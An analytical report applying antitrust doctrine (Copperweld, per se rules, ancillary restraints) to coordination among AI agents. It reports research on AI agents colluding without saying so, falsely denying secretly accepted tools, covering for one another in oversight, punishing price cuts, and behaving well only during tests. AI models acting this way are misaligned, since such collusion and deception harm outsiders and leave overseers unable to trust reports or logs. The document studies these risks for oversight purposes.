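# Using antitrust tests to tell harmful from acceptable cooperation among AI agents

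## What is being judged, and what antitrust law offers

Antitrust law, mostly called competition law outside the United States, stops businesses from escaping competition with one another. Its oldest target is the cartel, a group of competitors who agree to restrict their rivalry, such as by fixing prices or dividing up customers, and who produce nothing together that could justify it. But competitors also cooperate in ways that hardly anyone wants to forbid. Two drug companies may pool their laboratories to develop a medicine that neither could afford alone. This is a joint venture, a shared project in which competitors combine resources to make or do something. Joint ventures usually come with restraints, which are terms that limit what the parties may do independently. A promise not to undercut a rival's price and a promise not to launch a competitor to the joint medicine look much alike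 on paper, because both are promises to compete less. Courts need tests to tell them apart, and American judges have been working on theirs for more than a century.

The same difficulty arises with AI agents. These are software systems, often built on a large language model, that pursue a goal over many steps by choosing their own actions. Agents that work for different people can coordinate in ways that save everybody trouble or shift a burden onto somebody else. In this report, a coalition is a group of agents that coordinate, and an outsider is any person, firm or agent that is affected by the coordination but takes no part in it. How well can tests that courts built for firms distinguish good coalitions from bad ones?

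Most of the law comes from two provisions. Section 1 of the American Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would outlaw ordinary partnerships, because any contract restrains the people who sign it. In *Standard Oil* (1911) the Supreme Court read the words to cover only unreasonable restraints, and much of American doctrine since then concerns what counts as unreasonable. The European counterpart is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Its first paragraph prohibits agreements between "undertakings" (roughly, businesses), decisions of trade associations and "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition and may affect trade between member states. Its third paragraph exempts agreements that meet four conditions.

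A judge applying the tests in order first asks whether separate parties agreed on anything. If they did, the agreement may belong to a class that American courts condemn without studying its effects, under a per se rule; the nearest European idea is a restriction by object. A restraint can avoid this condemnation if it is ancillary, meaning subordinate to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary to it. The judge next rules out coalitions too weak to hurt anyone. For the rest, American courts weigh harms and benefits case by case under the rule of reason, and European authorities apply the four conditions of Article 101(3). Both approaches require deciding whose gains may offset whose losses, and whether safety, ethics or the environment may count. Information exchange, technical standards and joint research have their own guidance. When the parties are software, limits can also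 be built into them before they act.

### A rota at a free clinic

An invented case will help to try out the tests. A free clinic serves 1,000 patients, who each wait 20 days for an appointment. Twelve AI booking agents, each acting for 50 patients, agree to take turns booking slots. Double bookings fall, and the wait drops to 14 days for the agents' 600 patients but rises to 23 days for the other 400.

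Contractors who take turns winning public tenders are running a classic type of cartel, but doctors who take turns on night duty are not. The rota resembles both arrangements because it cuts waste but also makes 400 people who never agreed to it wait three days longer.

### An agreement between separate parties

Section 1 does not apply to a firm that acts alone. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp* (1984). Copperweld owned all of Regal Tube, a maker of steel tubing. When a newcomer, Independence Tube, ordered a tubing mill from the Yoder Company, Copperweld sent Yoder a warning letter. Yoder cancelled the order two days after receiving the letter (Robberson 1985, *Antitrust Law*), and Independence lost nine months. A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired with each other.

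The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to three. Chief Justice Burger, writing for the majority, treated parent and subsidiary as a single enterprise, which can no more conspire with itself than a person can. He wrote that their conduct was guided "not by two separate corporate consciousnesses, but one", a phrase quoted in *Antitrust Byte*, a law firm's note on the case. Coordination between two arms of one company removes no independent source of competition, because the company was only ever one source. Independence had still lost its nine months. Such cases can now be brought only under Section 2 of the Act, on monopolisation, which requires a firm that has a monopoly or comes dangerously close to one.

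*American Needle v. National Football League* (2010) shows the limits of the single-entity doctrine. The league's 32 teams, each a business with its own owners and managers, had handed the licensing of their logos to a jointly held company, which gave Reebok an exclusive ten-year licence for caps. American Needle, a cap maker that lost its own licence, sued. The lower courts held that the teams acted as one entity when they licensed their logos. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, in an opinion by Justice Stevens, who had dissented in *Copperweld*. He asked whether the arrangement, whatever its legal form, joined separate economic actors with separate interests and so took away independent centres of decision. It did, because each team could have licensed its own logos in competition with the others. The Court left a lower court to decide under the rule of reason whether the licence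 was lawful.

European courts reach much the same result through the idea of a single economic unit. In *Viho* (1996), Parker Pen had restricted each of its wholly owned subsidiaries to its own national territory. The Court of Justice held that Article 101(1) did not apply, even though the policy divided the common market, because the subsidiaries followed the parent's instructions and had no real freedom to choose their own conduct. The same idea can also count against a company. In *Akzo Nobel* (2009), the Court confirmed a presumption that a parent that owns all of a subsidiary's shares exercises decisive influence over it, so the European Commission can fine the parent for a cartel that the subsidiary joined.

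When a test of control and interest is applied to AI agents, the number of running copies doesn't matter. A company that uses a thousand copies of a model for its own business is one party, so coordination among the copies, however close, is not an agreement under Section 1. The twelve booking agents would be separate parties even if they all ran on one model, as long as each serves its own 50 patients and no common owner directs them. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) worry that a developer could relaunch a sanctioned "Model A" as "Model A.1" after changing one percent of its parameters. The test resists this kind of evasion because the relaunch doesn't change the owner.

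The word "agreement" is harder to apply when agents share a model. Two copies with the same training may make the same choice without any contact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that correlated decisions require some flow of information, but that the information can come from a common cause as well as from a message. It also describes how an agent that faces a near copy of itself may cooperate solely because it reasons that the other will probably choose as it does. American courts do not treat parallel conduct by itself as an agreement. The European concept of "concerted practice" is broader, but it also requires some direct or indirect contact between the parties. Both systems would therefore probably allow near copies to cooperate in this way.

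Even when agents coordinate deliberately, what they write may not show it. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, tried to detect collusion from the internal activations of language models. In one environment where collusion arose without instruction, the agents put the coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. An agent's own account is no more reliable as evidence. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered agents in a card game a secret tool, such as a private channel to a partner, which worked only after both partners had accepted it. This is nearly an agreement in the contract-law sense, and each acceptance was recorded. Zeng and Rudzicz then asked four recent models, in 456 follow-ups, whether they had accepted the tool. Three of the models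 denied their recorded acceptance a total of 72 times, almost always when the questioner could not check the record. These are simulated games, and the denials do not establish an intent to deceive, but anyone judging agents should rely on the system's logs rather than the agents' testimony.

A deeper mismatch is that under *Copperweld*, unity of interest ends the inquiry, whereas with AI agents it can be the problem. Suppose a company has one model write code and another check it. The check fails if the checker covers for the writer, but under *Copperweld* there is nothing to judge, because both models belong to the same company. Hammond and colleagues note that many proposals for keeping AI safe depend on systems *not* cooperating in this way, for example when one oversees another. A better threshold question for agents seems to be whether anybody was relying on them to decide separately.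 That question also sorts the decided cases sensibly, since cap makers could expect the football teams to compete for their business, while nobody was counting on Regal to compete with its parent.

### How AI researchers define collusion

Lawyers mostly ask what kind of agreement the parties made, while AI researchers have tended to start from the outcome. Hammond and colleagues use "AI collusion" to mean unwanted cooperation between AI systems. They deliberately keep the definition loose because it may make little sense to speak of a simple trading algorithm's intent to collude, and because the distinction between explicit collusion (with communication) and tacit collusion (without it) may not hold for agents whose communication looks nothing like ours. The term also covers agents that have no reason to compete but share a goal that their designers would reject.

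Defining collusion as unwanted cooperation leaves open who must object to it. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts this difficulty in its title. A commenter there replied that dictionaries offer a neutral criterion, which is that collusion is a secret agreement. The replies to that comment are fairly convincing. Friends who secretly plan a surprise party do not collude. And the OpenAI agents that coordinated an attack over an unsanctioned message board in July 2026 rarely seemed to be hiding from humans, yet nobody hesitated to call it collusion. Secrecy does not define collusion, but it is useful evidence of it, because people who expect disapproval tend to hide.

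In 2023 Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, offered a formal definition that does without both intent and disapproval. Let $\pi$ be the way all the agents behave in a baseline situation, $\pi'$ the way they behave in the case under suspicion, and $U^k$ the total reward that agent $k$ can expect, with later rewards discounted. As Zeng and Rudzicz restate it, $\pi'$ is *weakly collusive* if there are at least two colluders $C$ and at least one victim $V$, with no overlap between the groups, such that

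$$U^j(\pi') > U^j(\pi) \text{ for every } j \in C, \qquad U^i(\pi') < U^i(\pi) \text{ for every } i \in V.$$

*Strong* collusion also requires both $\pi$ and $\pi'$ to be Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent could do better if it alone changed its behaviour. Zeng and Rudzicz test only for weak collusion, on the grounds that language-model agents need not play equilibria.

If we count shorter waits as reward, the clinic rota is weakly collusive, because waits fell from 20 days to 14 for the agents' patients and rose from 20 to 23 for the others. Under this definition, though, victims must be players with rewards of their own, so an analyst would first have to model the 400 patients as players.

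Much harmless conduct also meets the formal criteria for collusion. When two firms jointly build a better product, they gain, and the rival that loses customers to them is a "victim". The LessWrong essay gives a sharper example, in which an untrusted agent tries to break into a data centre, a monitoring system catches it and alerts a human, and together they shut it down. The monitor and the human gain and the intruder loses, so under the formal criteria they have colluded against it.

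Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, a paper from September, tie the idea more closely to economics. They speak of collusion when agents sustain more than their equilibrium payoffs at the expense of a third party whose welfare falls below its equilibrium level. The equilibrium they mean is that of the one-shot game, in which agents meet once and have no future dealings to protect. Two shops that met only once would undercut each other; shops that meet every day may keep prices high, because each expects the other to retaliate against a cut. The third party, here the shoppers, need not be a player. If $w$ measures its welfare in each round and $W$ adds this up over time, again with a discount for later rounds, the harm condition is

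$$W(Q^0) < W(Q^{\text{Nash}}),$$

where $Q^0$ is the course of play that the agents keep to and $Q^{\text{Nash}}$ is endless repetition of the one-shot equilibrium.

Their formal definition also requires a punishment scheme. The agents follow a common path, and any agent that departs from it alone triggers retaliation that takes away at least as much as the agent gained by departing. This requirement reflects how cartels work, since their members are always tempted to cheat, but it makes the definition narrow. The booking agents' rota could meet it if they would exclude a member that jumped the queue. If they keep to their turns only because somebody instructed them to, the rota does not meet the definition, even though the 400 patients still wait 23 days.

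These definitions are good at flagging possible collusion, but they give little help in deciding which of the flagged cases are acceptable, since none of them takes into account what the cooperation achieves. Idowu and colleagues call the difficulty of distinguishing beneficial cooperation from harmful collusion the boundary problem. They survey how human institutions fight collusion, from fines and leniency for the first to confess to audits and auction design, and map each method onto AI systems. All of these methods depend on someone being able to tell which cooperation is harmful. If overseers punish too readily, agents may stop cooperating where it is useful, and if they are too lax, real collusion goes unpunished. Idowu and colleagues suspect that no universal threshold exists and that each domain needs its own picture of normal competitive behaviour, which may not exist for new uses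 of AI. Antitrust tests are used to separate harmful from acceptable cooperation among firms.

Any such test needs a baseline for judging whether somebody is worse off. Zeng and Rudzicz use the same game without the secret tools. Sivachandran and Paleja use the one-shot equilibrium, which they concede is generally hard to compute. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a group falls short of the best result it could have reached by cooperating. The choice of baseline can change whether the same conduct looks harmful. For the clinic, the natural baseline is the 20-day wait, against which the 400 patients lost three days. If the clinic had been about to fix its double bookings for everyone, they would have lost more.

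### What the legal tests take for granted

Antitrust judges can use measures that the clinic lacks, most importantly price. A cartel raises what buyers pay, and economists can estimate how much less they would have paid without it, but nobody pays at a free clinic. Waiting days can stand in for money up to a point, but a day's delay is trivial for one patient and dangerous for another, and patients do not trade days in a market that would show how to weigh one delay against the other. Judges also look at output, because firms that want to raise a price usually have to sell less. The booking agents do not decide how many appointments the clinic offers, only who gets them and how many go to waste.

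Lawyers define a market by asking where customers would turn if a product became more expensive or worse, and then calculate each firm's share of it. When agents share a computer cluster, a message board or a waiting list, it is often unclear what the market is. It is also unclear who the consumers are. The 400 patients buy nothing from the booking agents. They want the same slots as the agents' own patients, which makes them look more like rivals, and antitrust law does not normally protect rivals for their own sake. The law might not apply at all, because Section 1 concerns trade or commerce and Article 101 applies to undertakings, which have to engage in economic activity. In *FENIN* (2006) the Court of Justice held that Spanish public health bodies, which provided care free of charge, did not act as undertakings even when they bought medical supplies.

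Finally, the tests assume a court that can compel evidence, has rules about who must prove what, and has plenty of time. Reebok received its exclusive licence in 2000, and ten years later the Supreme Court settled only that the teams were capable of having made an agreement. Twelve booking agents could set up, revise and abandon a rota in an afternoon, and the clinic's administrator is more likely than a court to have to assess what they did.

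## Decide which coordination to forbid outright

Antitrust law has per se rules because no court can study the effects of every agreement. Among competitors, these rules mainly cover price fixing, bid rigging (agreeing on who will win a tender) and market division, in which competitors stay out of each other's territories or leave each other's customers alone.

*United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940) set the pattern for banning price fixing outright. Large oil companies each bought an independent producer's surplus and stored it to raise prices. They argued that competition had become ruinous. Cross (2021), in *Antitrust Law*, a handbook for federal judges, explains that the Supreme Court would not weigh this defence because it attacked competition itself, which Congress had already chosen by passing the Sherman Act. In *Trenton Potteries* (1927), the Court had also rejected the defence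 that a fixed price was reasonable. A reasonable price can become unreasonable as business conditions change, so judges would have had to supervise it indefinitely.

Price fixing is illegal even when the firms involved are too small to move the market. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court compared it to stunt flying over crowds. A skilled pilot may do it safely, but the authorities can punish him without showing that he endangered anyone. Courts treat market division the same way, arguably with more reason, since price fixers may still compete on quality, while firms that divide a market stop competing altogether. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), two providers of bar exam courses agreed that one would keep Georgia and the other the rest of the country. The price of the Georgia course rose from $150 to over $400.

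In Europe, a restriction by object needs no proof of its effects on the market, but *Groupement des cartes bancaires* (2014) narrowed that category. The group running the French bank-card system planned extra fees for members that issued many cards but signed up few shops. The Commission saw the fees as an attempt to hold back newcomers and treated them as a restriction by object, and the General Court agreed. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside, holding that the category covers only coordination harmful enough by its nature to make a study of effects unnecessary. It also held that judges must examine an agreement's content, aims and economic context before classifying it this way. The fees might have served to stop some banks from free-riding on others' efforts to recruit shops. The case went back to the General Court, where the Commission largely won in 2016, but on evidence of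 effects. Parties to a restriction by object can still seek an exemption under the four conditions of Article 101(3), which the American per se rule does not allow.

### How a practice enters or leaves the class

*Broadcast Music, Inc. v. CBS* (1979), usually known as *BMI*, changed how American judges decide which practices to forbid outright. Composers had authorised BMI and a similar organisation, ASCAP, to license their music, and each organisation sold broadcasters a blanket licence to its whole catalogue for one fee. Thousands of competing composers were therefore selling at a common price. The Supreme Court accepted that this was literally price fixing but declined to apply the per se rule. It asked instead whether the practice looked like one that would always or almost always restrict competition and reduce output, or like one designed to make the market more efficient. The blanket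 licence spared broadcasters thousands of negotiations, and no composer could have offered it alone.

Judges therefore add a practice to the class once they have seen enough of it to predict the result with confidence, unless it has a plausible benefit to competition. The claimed benefit has to fit the facts. In *General Leaseways* (1984), truck-leasing companies that repaired one another's vehicles claimed that their territorial limits stopped members from free-riding on the repair service. The appeals court did not believe them because, as Cross recounts, members already charged one another for repairs.

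Practices can also leave the per se class. Manufacturers who set a minimum resale price for their dealers broke a per se rule from 1911 until *Leegin* (2007), when the Supreme Court moved the practice to the rule of reason. Sometimes it is less clear whether a practice has left. In *Topco* (1972), the Court condemned small grocers for dividing territories for a shared house brand, although a lower court had found that this helped them compete with the big chains. Judge Posner later called the decision "dead as dodos", but the Supreme Court has never overruled it, and a federal district court still considered itself bound by it in 2018.

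The *BMI* approach is awkward for AI agents because new kinds of coordination have no track record, so a court would send nearly all of them to a full review, even those that later turned out badly. The clinic's rota would also get a full review, because fewer double bookings are a plausible benefit.

### When a ban costs less than a review

Per se rules rest on a comparison of error costs, and a simple calculation shows how it works. Suppose that a share $p$ of some class of agreements is harmful. Each harmful agreement does 100 units of damage if it goes ahead, and each of the others brings a benefit of 100. A ban stops them all, so its cost is the lost benefit, $100(1-p)$. A case-by-case review costs 10 per agreement, and the reviewer errs 20% of the time, by passing a harmful agreement or by blocking a good one. Either mistake costs 100, so a review costs

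$$10 + 0.2 \times 100 = 30$$

on average, whatever the value of $p$. The ban is cheaper when $100(1-p) < 30$, which means when $p$ exceeds 0.7. Below 0.3 it is cheaper still to leave the agreements alone, since that costs only $100p$.

The threshold depends heavily on how good the review is:

| Review | A ban is cheaper than review once $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|
| Costs 10, errs 20% of the time | 0.70 |
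| Errs 5% of the time | 0.85 |
| Errs 30% of the time | 0.60 |
| Costs 25 per case | 0.55 |
| Takes so long that half the harm comes before the ruling | 0.50 |

In the last row, a harmful agreement has already done 50 units of damage by the time the reviewer catches it, so the average loss under review rises to $30 + 40p$. Greater damage from each harmful agreement also lowers the threshold. If that damage were 300 units, and review were as fast and accurate as in the first row, the threshold would again be 0.5.

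The calculation leaves out deterrence, which favours a clear ban because people who know an agreement is forbidden may never make it. It also assumes that everyone can tell which agreements belong to the class. That is easy when two sales managers agree a price by phone, but much harder when two programs have each learned to keep prices high.

### Proposals for pricing agents

Section 1 does not reach tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high merely by watching one another. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, attributes this tolerance to a problem of proof. Collusion, as he defines it, is a strategy of rewarding rivals for high prices and punishing them for low ones. Courts cannot observe that strategy in a manager's mind, so they instead prohibit the conversations in which managers agree on it. A program's strategy can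 in principle be inspected, so Harrington proposes a per se ban on pricing algorithms with properties that sustain high prices through reward and punishment.

Investigators could look for such properties by reading the code or by feeding in market data and watching which prices come out. Reading the code works for simple learning programs that store a value for every price in every situation, but it fails for deep neural networks, so most cases would need the second method. Harrington suggests identifying the properties to ban by simulating markets, comparing the algorithms that reach high prices with those that compete, and rerunning the simulations with the suspect properties prohibited. He expects the harmful properties to be separable from the useful ones, because estimating demand or adjusting to costs does not require influencing what a rival charges next. He doubts that such a ban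 would fit Section 1, which requires an agreement, and would instead base it on the Federal Trade Commission's power over "unfair methods of competition".

Harrington measures a proposed ban by its likelihood ratio, the chance that it catches a collusive algorithm divided by the chance that it catches a competitive one. The error-cost calculation uses this ratio. Suppose a fifth of pricing algorithms collude, and a test flags 90% of those and 10% of the competitive ones. The ratio is 9, but only 69% of the flagged algorithms are collusive, just short of the 70% that a ban requires. If the test flagged only 5% of competitive algorithms, that share would rise to 82%. A test that sounds accurate can therefore be too weak to support a ban if collusion is uncommon.

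Sethi, in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (2026), goes further and argues that Section 1 already reaches these cases. On this account courts tolerate tacit collusion because they cannot distinguish it from honest reactions to the market, and because the available remedies, such as regulating prices, would do more harm than good. Software removes both obstacles, since experts can test it and a court can order a firm to stop using one design without dictating its prices. Sethi proposes a different test for each kind of software:

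- For hand-written rules that respond to rivals, experts read the code.
- For programs that learn by themselves, experts run them in a simulated market and watch for reward and punishment.
- For a pricing service that many rivals share, economists check whether subscribers' average price rises as more firms join.

The last test looks the weakest, because firms may also join when demand is rising and prices would have risen anyway. Courts have not moved toward Sethi's position so far. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court found no unlawful agreement among hotels that used the same pricing software, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

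*Certification* would move the test to before an agent enters the market. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper, bases its case on simulations in which two agents, both running a small DeepSeek reasoning model, set prices for 300 periods. The competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price $1.93. Agents told only to maximise profit charged $1.67 on average. The paper measures the result by the profit gain

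$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N},$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per firm, $\pi^N$ the competitive profit and $\pi^M$ the monopoly profit. The agents reached 0.44. By altering the model's internal activations, the researchers could move $\Delta$ from 0.01 to 0.78, yet a second model that read the agents' written reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32–34% throughout.

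The certificate would have to meet four conditions. The tests would stay off the public internet and change often. They would measure prices and profits and ignore stated intentions. The agent would face copies of itself as well as known colluders and competitors. The certificate would lapse if the firm changed the prompt or retrained the model. Low profit alone would not be enough to pass, because some agents told to avoid collusion charged $2.07, more than a monopolist would, and earned almost no extra profit. An agent might still recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. In error-cost terms, certification completes the review before any harm begins, but firms with harmless agents also have to pay for it and wait.

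Regulators could also audit the seller's records. In 2024 Hartline, Long and Zhang proposed to test them for *regret*, the extra profit that the seller could have made by choosing differently. In simplified form, let $x_t$ be the seller's price in period $t$, $y_t$ its rivals' prices and $\pi$ its profit. Its regret over $T$ periods is

$$R = \max_s \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\pi(s(x_t), y_t) - \pi(x_t, y_t)\right],$$

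where $s$ is any rule that replaces each price the seller charged with another. A seller that responds well to its market has almost no regret. A cartel member has a lot, because undercutting would have paid if the others had stood still. In the simulated market just described, a seller at the monopoly price earns about 34 per period, and it would have earned about 41 at $1.66 against an unchanged rival. The audit needs good estimates of demand but no access to the code. It would also fail a seller that is simply bad at pricing.

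### High prices without a cartel

All these proposals have to choose between judging results and judging strategies. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) cloned a simulated market while it was running and forced one agent in the clone to cut its price for one period. They then compared its rival's behaviour in the two copies, which shared the same random draws. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that charges 1.63 in the next period has matched the cut in full, a response of 1. Even a seller that cares only about today's profit follows a rival down by 0.29 to 0.44 of the cut. Tran and Yu call it enforcement if the rival responds more strongly than that and the cut is unprofitable.

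In one experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, was trained by reinforcement learning against scripted rivals and then paired with a copy of itself. One rival copied the model's last price. Another undercut the model about half the time unless a price war deterred it. Both kinds of training could lead the paired sellers to charge customers the same price, about twice cost, and earn roughly one and a half times the competitive profit. But after training against the copying rival, neither seller reacted when the other cut its price by 10%, and the seller that made the cut gained 0.39 of a period's competitive profit. After training against the undercutting rival, sellers in the main pair matched each other's cuts in full, and the seller that made the cut lost 0.18 of a period's competitive profit.

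A ban based on prices would treat incompetent pricing as collusion. Before training, for example, Qwen3-0.6B charged far more than a monopolist would and earned 13% of the competitive profit. Among nine pricing agents that worked from a prompt alone, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in 2 of 8 sessions. Many of the others followed crude rules. When Tran and Yu multiplied the currency unit by ten in one set of tests, six of seven agents settled at a different point between the competitive and monopoly prices, which would not happen if they were playing an equilibrium. Tran and Yu's results contradict the certification paper's assumption that only collusion can lift profits above the competitive level.

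A ban on strategies that punish price cuts would avoid that mistake, but it would permit sellers that never react to a cut, even though they charge customers as much as sellers that do. That may be acceptable, since a newcomer can undercut sellers that don't retaliate and keep the gain. The ban could also catch ordinary competition if investigators define punishment carelessly. A shop that matches its rivals' prices responds to every cut, and Harrington warns against a general ban on basing prices on rivals' past prices.

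Access is another obstacle, because Tran and Yu's audit needs a market that investigators can copy. For a deployed agent, they would have to build a replica or compare similar markets, and the results would be less certain. The audit tests only price cuts that last one period, so it may miss an agent that punishes only persistent undercutting. The agents' behaviour also depends on the prompt. When the researchers added a price to it, 12 of 19 trained versions of Qwen3-0.6B adopted that price instead of the one they had learned, which supports tying a certificate to a fixed prompt.

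Sethi's claim that targeting collusive algorithms creates no error costs seems too optimistic. Training against the undercutting rival produced an enforcer in only four of nine runs, and the 95% interval for the underlying share is 14% to 79%. A regulator considering a ban on every model trained this way could not tell from this evidence whether that share is above or below the 0.7 threshold.

### State laws on shared pricing software

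Two American states have chosen to regulate competitors' use of the same software, which is easier to check. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, amended the state's antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, to cover pricing tools that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data. It forbids using or distributing such a tool as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also forbids doing so if "the person coerces another person to set or adopt a recommended price", in the wording quoted by the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp. The law also makes it easier to bring a case without direct evidence of a conspiracy. Hovenkamp reports that it has already been invoked against software that uses data from competing petrol stations and can send new prices straight to the pumps.

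He also thinks the California law would have changed the result in *Gibson*. The coercion clause might not have, because the hotels could reject the software's recommendations, even though they usually followed them.

New York's law, in force since December 2025, is narrower but stricter. It covers software that gathers rental data from several landlords and recommends residential rents or other terms. The law treats a landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on these recommendations as having agreed not to compete. This is close to a per se rule, because nobody has to prove that landlords talked to each other or that the software affected rents.

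Neither law does much about separate agents that learn by themselves to keep prices high.

### Bans outside markets

A ban on coordination outside markets can't rely on prices or a century of cases, so it has to describe the conduct itself, narrowly enough that most of what it covers is harmful.

To stop agents from concealing their actions from an overseer, it is much better to forbid deleting or falsifying the logs the overseer relies on than to forbid concealment in general. Tampering with those logs has few honest uses, whereas a ban on concealment would also cover a booking agent that keeps one patient's diagnosis from another patient's agent, or a security monitor that hides from an intruder. It could even cover agents that use a compressed format people cannot read simply because it is quicker.

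The error-cost calculation gives a further reason to be strict about tampering with records, because tampering damages the review that would otherwise sort good cases from bad. If missing logs reduce the reviewer to guessing, errors rise to 50% and the review is no longer worth doing. That leaves a choice between banning the conduct and tolerating it, and with equal harms and benefits a ban is better once $p$ exceeds 0.5. A ban on tampering would still not cover open coordination, like much of what the OpenAI agents did on their message board in July.

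Another candidate is jointly deceiving a principal, the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. When a second agent confirms the first one's false report, the principal also loses a check on the first agent. The ban would have to cover agents with the same owner, which *Copperweld* would exempt. It should not cover bluffing against an opponent in a negotiation, or games and tests in which the principal has asked for deception. At the clinic, the administrator could forbid agents from confirming one another's false reports about free slots while leaving the rota itself open to review.

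Nobody seems to have measured $p$ for either kind of conduct. Zeng and Rudzicz counted false denials in one set of games, but did not measure what share of such denials would do harm in real use. To estimate that, researchers would first have to define the conduct, then draw a random sample of matching episodes from the logs of deployed agents and have independent reviewers judge each one using the full record and the affected people's accounts. Published incidents would be a biased sample, because people mostly report the episodes that went wrong. For tampering, the overseer would also need a second copy of the logs that the agents cannot access. The sample would have to be fairly large. If nine out of ten episodes were harmful, the 95% interval for $p$ would run from about 0.55 to nearly 1, which includes the 0.7 threshold. With ninety out of a hundred, it would run from about 0.82 to 0.95.

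## Ask whether the restriction serves a genuine joint project

Even a promise to fix prices or divide a market can escape the per se rule if it is ancillary to a legitimate joint project, in which case American judges review it under the rule of reason. The idea is much older than antitrust law. In *Mitchel v Reynolds* (1711), Reynolds, a baker in the London parish of St Andrew Holborn, had let his bakehouse to Mitchel for five years and given a £50 bond that he would not bake in the parish during the lease. When he did so anyway, Mitchel sued, and Reynolds argued that a promise not to practise one's trade was void. Chief Justice Parker enforced the bond. Without the promise, customers would have followed Reynolds, and Mitchel would have leased a bakehouse without its trade. The promise also covered only one parish and lasted only as long as the lease.

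William Howard Taft, then an appeals judge and later President, brought the idea into American antitrust law in *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel Co* (1898). The case involved six makers of iron pipe who chose among themselves which would win each city's order, while the others submitted higher bids for show. The companies argued that open competition would have ruined them, that their prices were reasonable and that they had no more than 30% of the country's capacity.

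Taft compared their agreement with promises that courts had long enforced. The seller of a business may promise not to compete with the buyer, a partner not to compete with the firm, and an assistant not to use the employer's secrets to set up a business nearby. Without such promises, few people would pay for a shop's goodwill or teach an assistant the trade. Taft concluded that courts should enforce a restraint only if it is "merely ancillary" to a lawful contract's main purpose and one party needs it to keep the benefits of the deal. A judge can also use the main purpose to decide how much restraint is enough, which for Mitchel meant protection in his parish but not in the whole of England.

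The pipe makers had no project apart from the restraint, so a court could assess it only by personal opinion of how much competition is good for trade. Taft wrote that judges who had tried this had "set sail on a sea of doubt". The pipe makers' prices give some support to his caution. They charged $24.25 a ton for pipe in Atlanta that they could have delivered at a profit for $17 or $18.

Taft's test requires that the parties have a legitimate project apart from the restraint, and that the restraint be subordinate to that project and reasonably necessary to it. Most of the disagreement is about the word "necessary".

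### How necessary a restraint has to be

Atlas Van Lines moved household goods across the United States through 490 local moving companies. After deregulation began in 1979, these companies could more easily take interstate jobs for themselves, and some used Atlas's equipment and training for those jobs without paying Atlas. In 1982 Atlas announced that it would drop any company that kept doing this. A company that wanted interstate business of its own would have to run it through a separate firm, with a new name and no access to Atlas's facilities.

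In *Rothery Storage & Van Co. v. Atlas Van Lines, Inc.*, Bork (1986) accepted the policy as ancillary because Atlas would have spent less on training and reputation if competitors could use them for free. He did not ask whether Atlas could have survived without the policy. He thought judges should not "calibrate degrees of reasonable necessity", because the lawfulness of an arrangement would then depend on exactly how efficient it was. But he said that any part of a restraint that suppresses competition without making the project more efficient is not ancillary.

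A court was similarly lenient with AMN Healthcare, an agency that places travelling nurses in hospitals. AMN had more requests than it could fill and passed some to other agencies, including Aya, which promised in return not to recruit AMN's employees. Smith (2021), in *Aya Healthcare Services v. AMN Healthcare*, found the promise reasonably necessary because without it AMN "would likely be less willing or unwilling" to share work with competitors. Aya objected that the promise had no end date. Smith answered that a judge should assess the promise as of when the parties made it, and that it encouraged them to work together at that time.

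*Leinani Deslandes v. McDonald's USA LLC* (Easterbrook, 2023) concerned a clause in which every McDonald's franchisee promised not to hire anyone who worked at another McDonald's restaurant or had left one within the past six months. The trial judge had called the clause ancillary because it was part of a franchise contract, and each new franchise increases the amount of food sold. Easterbrook wanted more evidence, because the clause itself might do nothing to increase sales. If a restaurant pays to train its staff, the clause can protect that investment. But if workers pay for their own training by accepting low starting wages, the clause stops them from earning the money back elsewhere.

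Easterbrook then asked why a restaurant in North Dakota could not hire a worker from North Carolina, when fast-food workers look for jobs locally. He also asked why the ban lasted throughout a worker's employment and for six months afterward, rather than only until the restaurant had recovered its training costs. McDonald's would have to answer these questions, because a defendant has to prove that a restraint is ancillary. The company also could not excuse harm to workers by pointing to benefits for diners.

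Judge Ripple agreed with the decision but wanted to keep this kind of inquiry short, because a court that studies the full economics of a restraint before classifying it has in effect already carried out a rule-of-reason review. He suggested that a restraint's scope and duration may be enough to show that it is not reasonably necessary. In a student note for a Columbia law journal, Sweat argues that the McDonald's decision contradicts *Polk Bros.* (1985), an earlier ruling by the same court. The two decisions seem to conflict less than Sweat claims. *Polk Bros.* treats a restraint as ancillary when it may contribute to the success of a joint venture, and Easterbrook was asking McDonald's to show how its clause did so.

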